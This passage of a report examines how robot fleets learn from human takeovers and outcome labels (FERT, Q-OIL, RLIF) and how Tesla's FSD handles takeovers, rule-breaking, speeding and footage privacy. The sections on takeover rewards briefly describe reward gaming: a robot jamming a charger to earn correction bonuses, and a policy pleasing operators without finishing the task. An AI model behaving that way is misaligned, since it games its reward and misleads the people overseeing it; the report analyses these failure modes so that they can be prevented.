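2. It turns each frame into a list of numbers describing the camera images and the joint positions.
3. It compares this clip with every stored successful attempt. Each frame of the clip is matched to a frame of the success, and successive matches may move forward by one or two frames, which allows for differences in speed.
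4. It takes the best-matching stretch from each success, keeps the ten closest and extends each by a second at both ends.
5. It raises the priority of the examples in those stretches. Training then draws examples in proportion to their priority.

The priority rule is

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the example inside a retrieved stretch

New examples start with a sampling weight of 0.5. After one failure, the weight of an example wholly inside a retrieved stretch rises to 1.44, while that of an example outside falls to 0.44, so training draws the first about three times as often. The weight of an example that matched every failure would approach 1 / (1 − 0.88), or about 8.3. The actions in the failed attempt are never imitated.

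*Learning from Fleet Experience* supports the rule with a simple model in which a task consists of independent stages. In that model, the benefit of one more example is proportional to the square of the stage's failure rate. If one stage fails 20 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent, an example from the first is 16 times as useful. The search relies on the cause of a failure being near the end of the attempt. If a crooked manual stops the lid from closing two minutes later, FERT will retrieve examples of closing lids.

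The table gives success rates in per cent, with fleet sizes in brackets. The starting policies had learned from corrections, and the best operator varied by task.

| Task | Average operator | Best operator | Starting policy | FERT, smallest fleet | FERT, largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 90.8 | 100 | 98.3 | 96.7 (4) | 99.2 (16) |
| Clothes folding | 82.5 | 100 | 85.8 | 83.3 (4) | 98.3 (16) |
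| Phone charging | 71.7 | 95 | 60.0 | 40.0 (2) | 97.5 (16) |
| Stool assembly | 83.3 | 100 | 81.7 | 75.0 (8) | 93.3 (32) |
| Phone packing | 75.0 | 95 | 79.2 | 50.8 (4) | 98.3 (96) |

With the largest fleets, FERT averaged 97.3 per cent success, 16.7 percentage points above the operators' average and about level with the 98 per cent averaged by the best operator on each task. Choosing the best of six people after only 20 attempts each overstates their reliability, and the most successful individual across all five tasks averaged 88 per cent. FERT appears to have turned the work of uneven operators into policies about as reliable as a specialist in each task.

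The smallest fleet ended below its starting policy on every task. On flowers and clothes, the drop was two or three attempts out of 120 and could be chance. On phone packing, success fell from 79.2 to 50.8 per cent with four robots and to 70.8 with eight. The engineers suggest that small fleets collect too few kinds of success to match the failures they meet. The policy may also have forgotten some of what it had learned, since FERT trained on neither the original demonstrations nor the corrections.

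With 16 robots packing phones, FERT succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time with retrieval, but only 64.2 per cent when it drew evenly from all successes, which was 15 points worse than the starting policy. The project includes a proof that a small training step on even draws should improve a policy, but the proof assumes that the successes come from the current policy, and the real store also holds attempts by older versions. Success also fell to 57.5 per cent without the extra second at each end of the retrieved stretches, to 70.8 per cent when FERT forgot old priorities faster (a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.88), and to 75.0 per cent when it updated the robots' policy five times as often. A company adopting FERT could easily make its robots worse before it found settings that suited its own task.

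### Rewarding or penalising a takeover

Training with FERT doesn't require deciding what a takeover implies about the robot, but training a fleet whose operators still step in does. Reinforcement learning can treat a takeover as a reward, a penalty or neither, and each choice gives the policy a different incentive.

Q-OIL adds a bonus to every step of a correction. Teegavarapu and colleagues use two critics to keep this bonus where it belongs:

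task score = task reward + discount × next task score

optimistic score = task reward + bonus + discount × next task score

The policy learns to choose actions with a high optimistic score. It also imitates the corrections directly, with a tenth of the weight. Both formulas end with the task score, so the bonus counts only for the step that earned it.

With a single critic, the "next score" would include later bonuses. Suppose the discount is 0.99, the bonus is 0.05 and the operator steers for 50 steps after a jam. Discounted to the start of the takeover, the bonuses total 0.05 × (1 − 0.99^50) / 0.01, or almost 2. Success at the task is worth at most 1, so the robot would gain more by jamming the charger and waiting for help than by packing the phone. With two critics, the action that causes the jam earns no bonus.

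Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this by varying the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. As the bonus grew, success in simulation fell with one critic but hardly changed with two. The separation is incomplete, because raising a neural network's score for one situation also raises its score for similar ones, and the moment before a takeover can look much like the moment after it.

On three tasks with a single physical arm, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than the methods it was compared with and needed about 30 per cent less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve pretrained policies on a two-armed robot. After this training, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of 30 attempts, while the same kind of training without the bonus never produced a success. The robot poured coffee beans successfully in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10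 without the bonus. One person supervised the training on the single arm, and none of these tests used a fleet, so Q-OIL has not yet been tested with many operators correcting one shared policy.

RLIF, an earlier method that Teegavarapu and colleagues used for comparison, by contrast gives a negative reward to what the robot did just before a takeover. This makes sense if operators step in exactly when something is wrong, even if their corrections are not good.

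A policy trained to avoid takeovers may learn to satisfy the operator without finishing the task. For example, a robot that holds the charger safely above the box makes no visible mistake. An operator who steps in when progress stalls, as most people in the *Q-OIL* study did, would still take over, but a patient or busy operator might not. Mistakes that the operator's cameras do not show also go unpenalized, so the policy does not learn to avoid them. The takeover penalty can also discourage good work. In the shape-placing experiment, people needlessly interrupted almost 10 per cent of the attempts that the competent robot would have completed. Adding a reward for finishing the task limits all three problems, provided that someone correctly judges whether the task is finished.

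When four people supervised training in simulation, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. A method that stores corrections as ordinary experience, with no bonus or penalty, also failed. LWD stores corrections the same way and succeeded, but it started from a pretrained model and hundreds of hours of recordings. A bonus for corrections may therefore matter most when a policy has had little training and rarely succeeds by itself.

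### Outcome labels are human judgements too

All the fleet methods depend on people to decide which attempts succeeded. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day. Operators had to label every attempt, reset the table afterward and watch for danger, so FERT replaced one kind of human work with another that needs less skill.

A label also sets a standard for what counts as success. Under the phone-packing rules, an attempt fails if the robot makes no progress for eight seconds, and under the flower-arranging rules, it fails if the robot moves the vase more than two centimetres. A policy can follow such rules closely, as in Amin and colleagues' collar test, where the robot learned to fold shirts with the collar up once the label required it. If people at one site accept a loose lid and people at another reject it, the shared policy is trained on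 contradictory labels. In the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts and two others failed in most of theirs. Differences between machines or tables could explain this, but so could stricter labelling, and the project did not have several people label the same attempts.

Random errors in labels do most harm while a policy is weak. If p is the true success rate and people mistakenly accept a fraction f of failures, then

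share of failures among accepted attempts = (1 − p)f / [p + (1 − p)f]

If 10 per cent of failed attempts are wrongly accepted (f = 10 per cent), failures make up 29 per cent of accepted attempts when the policy succeeds 20 per cent of the time, but only 2 per cent when it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to begin with demonstrations, as all the fleet projects did.

Training preserves failures that people consistently mistake for successes. If everyone accepts a lid that looks shut from above but is loose at the back, loose lids will make up a growing share of the remaining failures as training removes the ones people notice. More robots would not help, because the labels would share the same bias. Evaluators who looked at the box from the same angle would also miss the problem in the final test, but a switch under the lid would detect it.

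Labeling errors also affect the methods differently. In FERT, marking a failure as a success adds bad actions to those the policy imitates, while marking a success as a failure mostly wastes a search. In RECAP, marking a success as a failure attaches a large penalty to the whole attempt and makes every situation in it look worse. Wang and colleagues counted all 188 hours of deliberate exploration as unsuccessful, which may have taught their critic to undervalue some good recoveries.

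### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Each of these papers compares its own method with its own reimplementations of other methods, and the results for RECAP show how much this can matter. Physical Intelligence reports large gains from RECAP, but *SOP* found it weaker than human-gated DAgger, and *Learning while Deploying* (LWD) found the two equal. The LWD paper's version of RECAP used one policy and one threshold for all eight tasks, whereas the original trains a separate policy and sets a separate threshold for each. The paper also gave RECAP two rounds of about 60 robot-hours, twice as much new robot time as LWD, but no new corrections.

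In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, RECAP lowered phone-packing success from 79.2 to 75.0 per cent. This version of RECAP used a single round of training, a simpler value function and 458 new attempts. FERT reached 98.3 per cent in the 9,834-attempt run, so the 23-point gap is weak evidence of which method learns more from the same data.

RLT, another baseline in that project, freezes the policy and trains a small network to adjust its actions, using rewards and corrections from one robot. After about 40 phone-packing attempts, it raised success from 79.2 to 85.0 per cent, while FERT needed 16 robots to reach 86.7 per cent. At the pace of the 96-robot run, 16 robots would make about 1,600 attempts in a day. A company with few robots and a skilled operator might therefore do better with RLT, while one with many robots and few skilled operators has more reason to choose FERT.

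The fleet evidence also comes from few organizations. *SOP*, *Learning while Deploying* and *Learning from Fleet Experience* all used AgiBot robots and involved AgiBot staff. AgiBot sells robots, so it benefits if larger fleets learn better. RECAP's results come from Physical Intelligence, which has a similar interest in its own models. The two companies used different machines and tasks, and both found that judging actions by their outcome works better than imitation, so that general finding is more credible than any particular ranking of methods. The Q-OIL study comes mainly from academia, but it did not use a fleet.

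Some researchers expect simulation to make most of this data unnecessary, and their case is strongest for learning from outcomes. A simulator can detect whether the lid is shut, reset the table instantly and run thousands of robots without an operator. The 9,834 attempts that occupied 96 robots for a day would be a modest experiment in simulation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning in simulation has already produced strong policies for single tasks. But a policy also learns the simulator's errors, and the fleets worked with bending flower stems, cloth, liquids and cardboard sheets that stick together, all of which are hard to model. Physical robots also reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. Simulation could replace much of the early practice, leaving fleets to find and correct the remaining errors, and there would be fewer of these as simulators improved.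 None of the papers on the four methods measures how many simulated hours would replace an hour on a physical robot, so the evidence does not yet show how large a fleet would still be worth running.

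## What is known from commercial fleets

Commercial fleets can be far larger than the research fleets, but their owners publish much less about what they do with the recordings. The research fleets also had paid operators who followed a protocol, while many of the people who take over in commercial fleets are customers who do so for their own reasons. Tesla is the easiest to study, because regulators, reporters and former employees have each described parts of how it trains its cars. Its cars are also a useful test of whether a shared policy picks up people's bad habits.

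### What Tesla does with a takeover

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), says Tesla was shipping it to 1.3 million cars by June 2026. One neural network takes in camera video, maps and the route, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Tesla trains it on data from the whole fleet and searches the fleet's recordings for rare situations that would be hard to stage.

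Elluswamy also described a takeover in which a driver intervened after the car passed close to a person walking a dog at night. Tesla reran the clip with newer driving software and checked that the car now gave the pedestrian more room. Such replays are possible because a second network generates the camera views that would follow from different actions. Used this way, the takeover is a test case, and the driver's steering need not enter the training data.

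Tesla also asks drivers why they took over. Since an update in late April 2026, a prompt has stayed on the screen after each takeover until the driver chooses Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or records a voice note, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*. In its release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, Tesla asks owners to help improve the software by picking a reason. It also attributes better handling of complicated traffic lights to reinforcement learning on hard examples from the fleet.

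FSD may learn to copy what drivers do after they take over, as a policy does in human-gated DAgger, but this is still an inference. Electrek writes that the tags give Tesla a "cleaner training signal", which is plausible, but engineers could equally use the tags to sort clips for inspection.

Tesla's use of demonstrations is better documented. *Article 39*, a Tesla filing in support of European approval, describes the core of FSD as a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". For this purpose, trained operators had driven about 1.95 million miles by hand in Europe, roughly twice the distance that Tesla's test fleet had covered there with FSD engaged. Tesla calls the recordings of this driving Golden Manual data. It does not explain why it pays people to drive when its customers already drive so much, but one plausible reason is that it can tell employees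 how to drive.

### Remote staff for taxis and robots

In May 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla ran about 50 robotaxis in Austin, some with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. When the service started in June 2025, other monitors watched remotely and could take control. Former employees told Reuters that labellers, who mark up video for training, could see in the recordings when a remote monitor had taken over. The employees did not describe what engineers then did with the recordings.

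Waymo, which runs fully driverless taxis in 11 US metropolitan areas, uses remote staff differently. The company says that a car in a confusing scene can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera views and answers it or suggests a path. The car's software keeps control and can reject the advice. A record of such an exchange pairs a scene with an answer, for instance that a lane is closed. It could be used to train a network to recognise closed lanes, but it contains no human steering to imitate. Waymo has an obvious reason to train on the answers, since they label the scenes its software had trouble with, but having remote staff does not prove that it does so.

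Some warehouse robots get human help in much the same way. Plus One Robotics sells systems that send a picture to a remote worker when the software cannot determine which item an arm should pick, and the worker points one out. Home robots need fuller human control. When 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it told buyers they could book an employee to guide the robot remotely through a chore it had not learned, and that this would help it learn. The offer shows that 1X intended to train on work in customers' homes, but not how much the robots have learned since. The AgiBot papers on restocking shops give far more detail, though they describe trials rather than a retailer's daily business.

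### A rolling stop by design

Tesla's best-known case of a car breaking a traffic rule came from a function the company released, rather than from the example of careless drivers. In October 2020, Tesla gave FSD test users "rolling stop", which let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. Tesla described the function in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a document for the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

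The car came to a complete stop unless seven conditions held. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour with good visibility. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

Tesla's engineers may well have had human drivers in mind, but they wrote this behaviour as a rule. Streetsblog's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws* reported that the function came with the "average" and "assertive" driving profiles, so customers played a part too. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable the function on 53,822 cars with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. Engineers can't simply disable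 a habit that a network has learned. They have to change the training data or the reward, retrain the network, and check that the habit has gone.

Incomplete stops continued after the function ended. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD, and Fortune (2023) listed failing to stop completely among the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions. The cars also did not always follow speed limits. These faults could have come from another programmed rule, faulty perception or learned behaviour.

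### What annotators were told to leave out

Annotators mark lanes, signs and objects in video and pick out good and bad driving. The instructions they receive can change a car's behaviour without anyone programming a rule or copying a driver. In 2024, Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla annotators. Seven described a sometimes relaxed attitude to road rules, according to Quartz. Some said managers had told them to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs, meaning that they would not train the system to obey those signs. A former worker, also quoted in InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*, thought the idea was to make the car drive "like a human would, not a robot".

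If these accounts are right, a car could turn right on red despite a sign forbidding it, even if every driver in its training data had obeyed such signs, because nobody had taught the network that the sign mattered. Such an instruction also creates a shared bias, because all the annotators who follow it leave out the same signs. However, the workers could describe only their own instructions, so their accounts don't establish that the finished software ignored the signs. Another part of it may have handled them.

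Managers also influence the training data when they decide which faults to work on. Annotators told Business Insider that they had to prioritize problems encountered by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and by people who post videos of their cars. Two years later, four former employees told Reuters about similar projects, which began with a news report or a social-media post. In one case, light reflected from a passenger's watch had blinded a camera and shut FSD down. A fault on a road that no well-known driver uses may wait much longer for attention, even if many ordinary customers take over there.

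### What the network may have learned from drivers

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk notes that people rarely come to a full stop at stop signs. It is therefore plausible that a network could inherit this habit from human drivers. If it imitated them faithfully, it would also roll through stop signs, even long after the programmed rolling-stop function was removed.

Tesla's statements support this mechanism in general. In October 2025, Elluswamy wrote that robots pick up values "aligned with what humans value" when they learn from recordings of people, as Teslarati reported. His example was a car that must choose between driving through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Most people would accept entering the lane, although a strict rule might forbid it. But people also value getting home sooner, and imitation alone provides no way to separate sensible exceptions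 from bad habits.

Engineers can draw that distinction by choosing whose driving to copy. Tesla can, for example, instruct its Golden Manual drivers to stop fully. Its test results suggest that stop signs remain a weak point, whatever the reason. In 2025, FSD passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests (93 per cent) on fixed routes in six European cities, compared with 99 per cent of intersection tests. A test failed if the trained safety driver had to step in to keep the car safe or within the law. Tesla reports no safety-critical failures, so some of the 191 stop-sign failures may have been incomplete stops that endangered nobody. The published totals do not separate incomplete stops from other errors, such as stopping in the wrong place.

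### Where the speeding comes from

For its May 2026 report, Reuters interviewed nine former labellers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. Five of the employees said clips regularly showed FSD speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority. One said cars regularly exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 miles per hour after Tesla introduced a faster mode called Mad Max. Another said they had seen a car going 60 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour zone. Seven of the labellers said they would not trust FSD to drive them.

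Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla’s self-driving AI won’t ride in it* (2026) summarises Tesla's earlier position that FSD requires active supervision and performs better than human drivers per mile. In the European filing, Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent lower rates of major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, but adds that such comparisons are not causal estimates.

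The interviews are good evidence that FSD sped and that staff knew about it. They are weaker evidence of how often it happened, because labellers saw only the clips that managers assigned. They also don't establish how the speeding began, since treating it as unimportant explains only why it persisted.

FSD can exceed the speed limit without having learned to from speeding drivers. According to the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* section of Tesla's owner's manual, the driver chooses a speed profile, from Sloth, which stays under the limit, to Mad Max. The car also uses posted limits, navigation data, the speed of other vehicles and historical data from other Teslas. The speeds at which people drive can therefore affect the car's speed on the road, even if every driver in the training data obeyed the limit. The car may also have the wrong speed limit for the road.

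Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match the traffic around it. To support the request, it analysed 680 moments when a test car was above the detected limit. In all but 12, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. This result is consistent with a car designed to keep up with traffic, but also with one that learned to do so from people. The analysis also can't show how fast FSD drives on an empty road, because Tesla chose only moments with another vehicle nearby.

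Tesla could separate the causes by retraining the network without the stretches in which human drivers exceeded the limit, while leaving the speed profile and the historical data unchanged. It could then measure the car's speed on empty roads. If the car sped less, that would show that drivers' recordings had contributed to its speeding. Outsiders could compare FSD's speeds in places with the same speed limits but different driving habits, although this is a weaker test because local traffic also affects the car directly.

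In October 2025, US authorities opened an investigation into traffic violations with Tesla's FSD engaged, including driving through red lights. The investigation covers about 2.9 million cars, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). A regulator may not need to know what causes such faults, but the cause determines whether Tesla can fix them by changing a setting or has to retrain the network.

### Whose takeovers enter the pool

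Drivers decide when to turn FSD on. Tesla acknowledges in its European filing that traffic, weather, time of day and the difficulty of the road could influence this choice, and that its fleet-wide studies do not control for these factors. Only about a third of the nearly 2 billion miles driven with FSD in 2025 were off the highway. Reuters cites research that motorists often avoid driver-assistance systems in complicated traffic that makes them feel unsafe. Drivers cannot correct FSD when it is off, so the pool may contain few corrections from the roads where the policy most needs them.

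At the other extreme, some owners use FSD for 95 per cent of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). These owners encounter more of its mistakes than occasional users do. They may also be more tolerant of those mistakes, since less tolerant owners would use FSD less.

Drivers also choose when to interrupt. According to the owner's manual, they can override FSD whenever they are uncomfortable or unsure about what it will do, and two of the four reasons on the prompt, Preference and Discomfort, need not involve an error. In an invented example, FSD drives 1,000 stretches of road at the speed limit and 1,000 at ten miles per hour above it. If drivers take over on 5 per cent of the lawful stretches because the car feels slow, and on 1 per cent of the fast ones because it feels reckless, the pool gains 50 corrections towards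 speeding and 10 away from it. A method that penalises whatever came before a takeover would discourage lawful driving more often than speeding.

The controls may have the opposite effect. Pressing the brake switches FSD off, so a driver who brakes to slow down always produces a takeover. A driver who wants to go faster can change the profile with a scroll button. The manual also suggests pressing the accelerator lightly if the car fails to resume at a stop sign or traffic light. A collection of takeovers alone could therefore miss many of the times drivers wanted to go faster. Which effect is larger depends on what Tesla records and how it uses those records.

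FSD switches itself off after automatic emergency braking, or when someone opens a door or releases the driver's seat belt. These events don't reflect a human's judgement of the policy, so engineers have to remove them before treating the remaining disengagements as criticism of it.

Asking for reasons should help to separate taste from danger, but only if drivers answer honestly. Several told Electrek that they tap any option to clear the screen, partly because the categories do not always fit. Others double-tap the microphone button, which sends an empty voice note. Even a little random tapping can spoil a rare category. Suppose 5 per cent of takeovers are truly critical, a fifth of drivers choose among the four options at random, and everyone else answers correctly. The share of all takeovers that drivers mark as critical is

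0.05 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25) + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.0425 + 0.0475 = 0.09

Fewer than half of these would be critical. When the prompt was optional, only drivers who cared enough to answer did so. Making it compulsory therefore gave Tesla a broader sample with more false answers.

Another recent feature, announced in the 2026 release notes, shows owners how far they have travelled with FSD without an intervention, and it may change when they take over. A driver proud of a long run may let a small mistake pass, and the record would then look as if the driver had approved of it. Takeovers can also come late when the error is more serious. Two former employees told Reuters that they had seen clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised pedestrians in crosswalks.

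### What customers and bystanders are told

When Tesla introduced voice notes in 2023, an on-screen card invited drivers to send "an anonymous message describing your experience" of up to ten seconds. Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11* predicted that the car would also send camera views and driving data, as it had when drivers pressed an earlier feedback button. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) reports that the 2026 prompt still describes the voice message as anonymous. Drivers might reasonably take that to cover only their voice, but video of the route to their home can also identify them.

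A separate setting controls whether recordings are shared. According to Tesla's 2021 release notes, in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Terms*, images from the cabin camera stayed in the car unless the owner had enabled data sharing. *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024) reports that annotators review footage from owners who opt in and from Tesla's own test drivers. This adds another layer of selection, since owners who agree to share may drive differently from those who refuse.

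Owners who agreed to share footage did not necessarily know who would watch it. Reuters reported in 2023 that groups of Tesla employees had privately shared invasive videos and photographs from customers' cars between 2019 and 2022. One showed a car hitting a boy on a bicycle. A California resident then sued the company in a proposed class action. Workers later told Business Insider that Tesla had restricted access to clips outside people's assigned projects and added watermarks to some images to trace leaks. Bystanders recorded by the cameras, like the boy, have no setting to control whether footage of them is shared.

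In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation treats video of an identifiable person as personal data, whether of a driver, a pedestrian or someone at home with a robot. A company needs a legal basis for using the video and has to tell people what it collects and why. If that basis is consent, people can withdraw it at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. A company can delete a recording, but a policy already trained on it still reflects it until engineers retrain the policy without that data.
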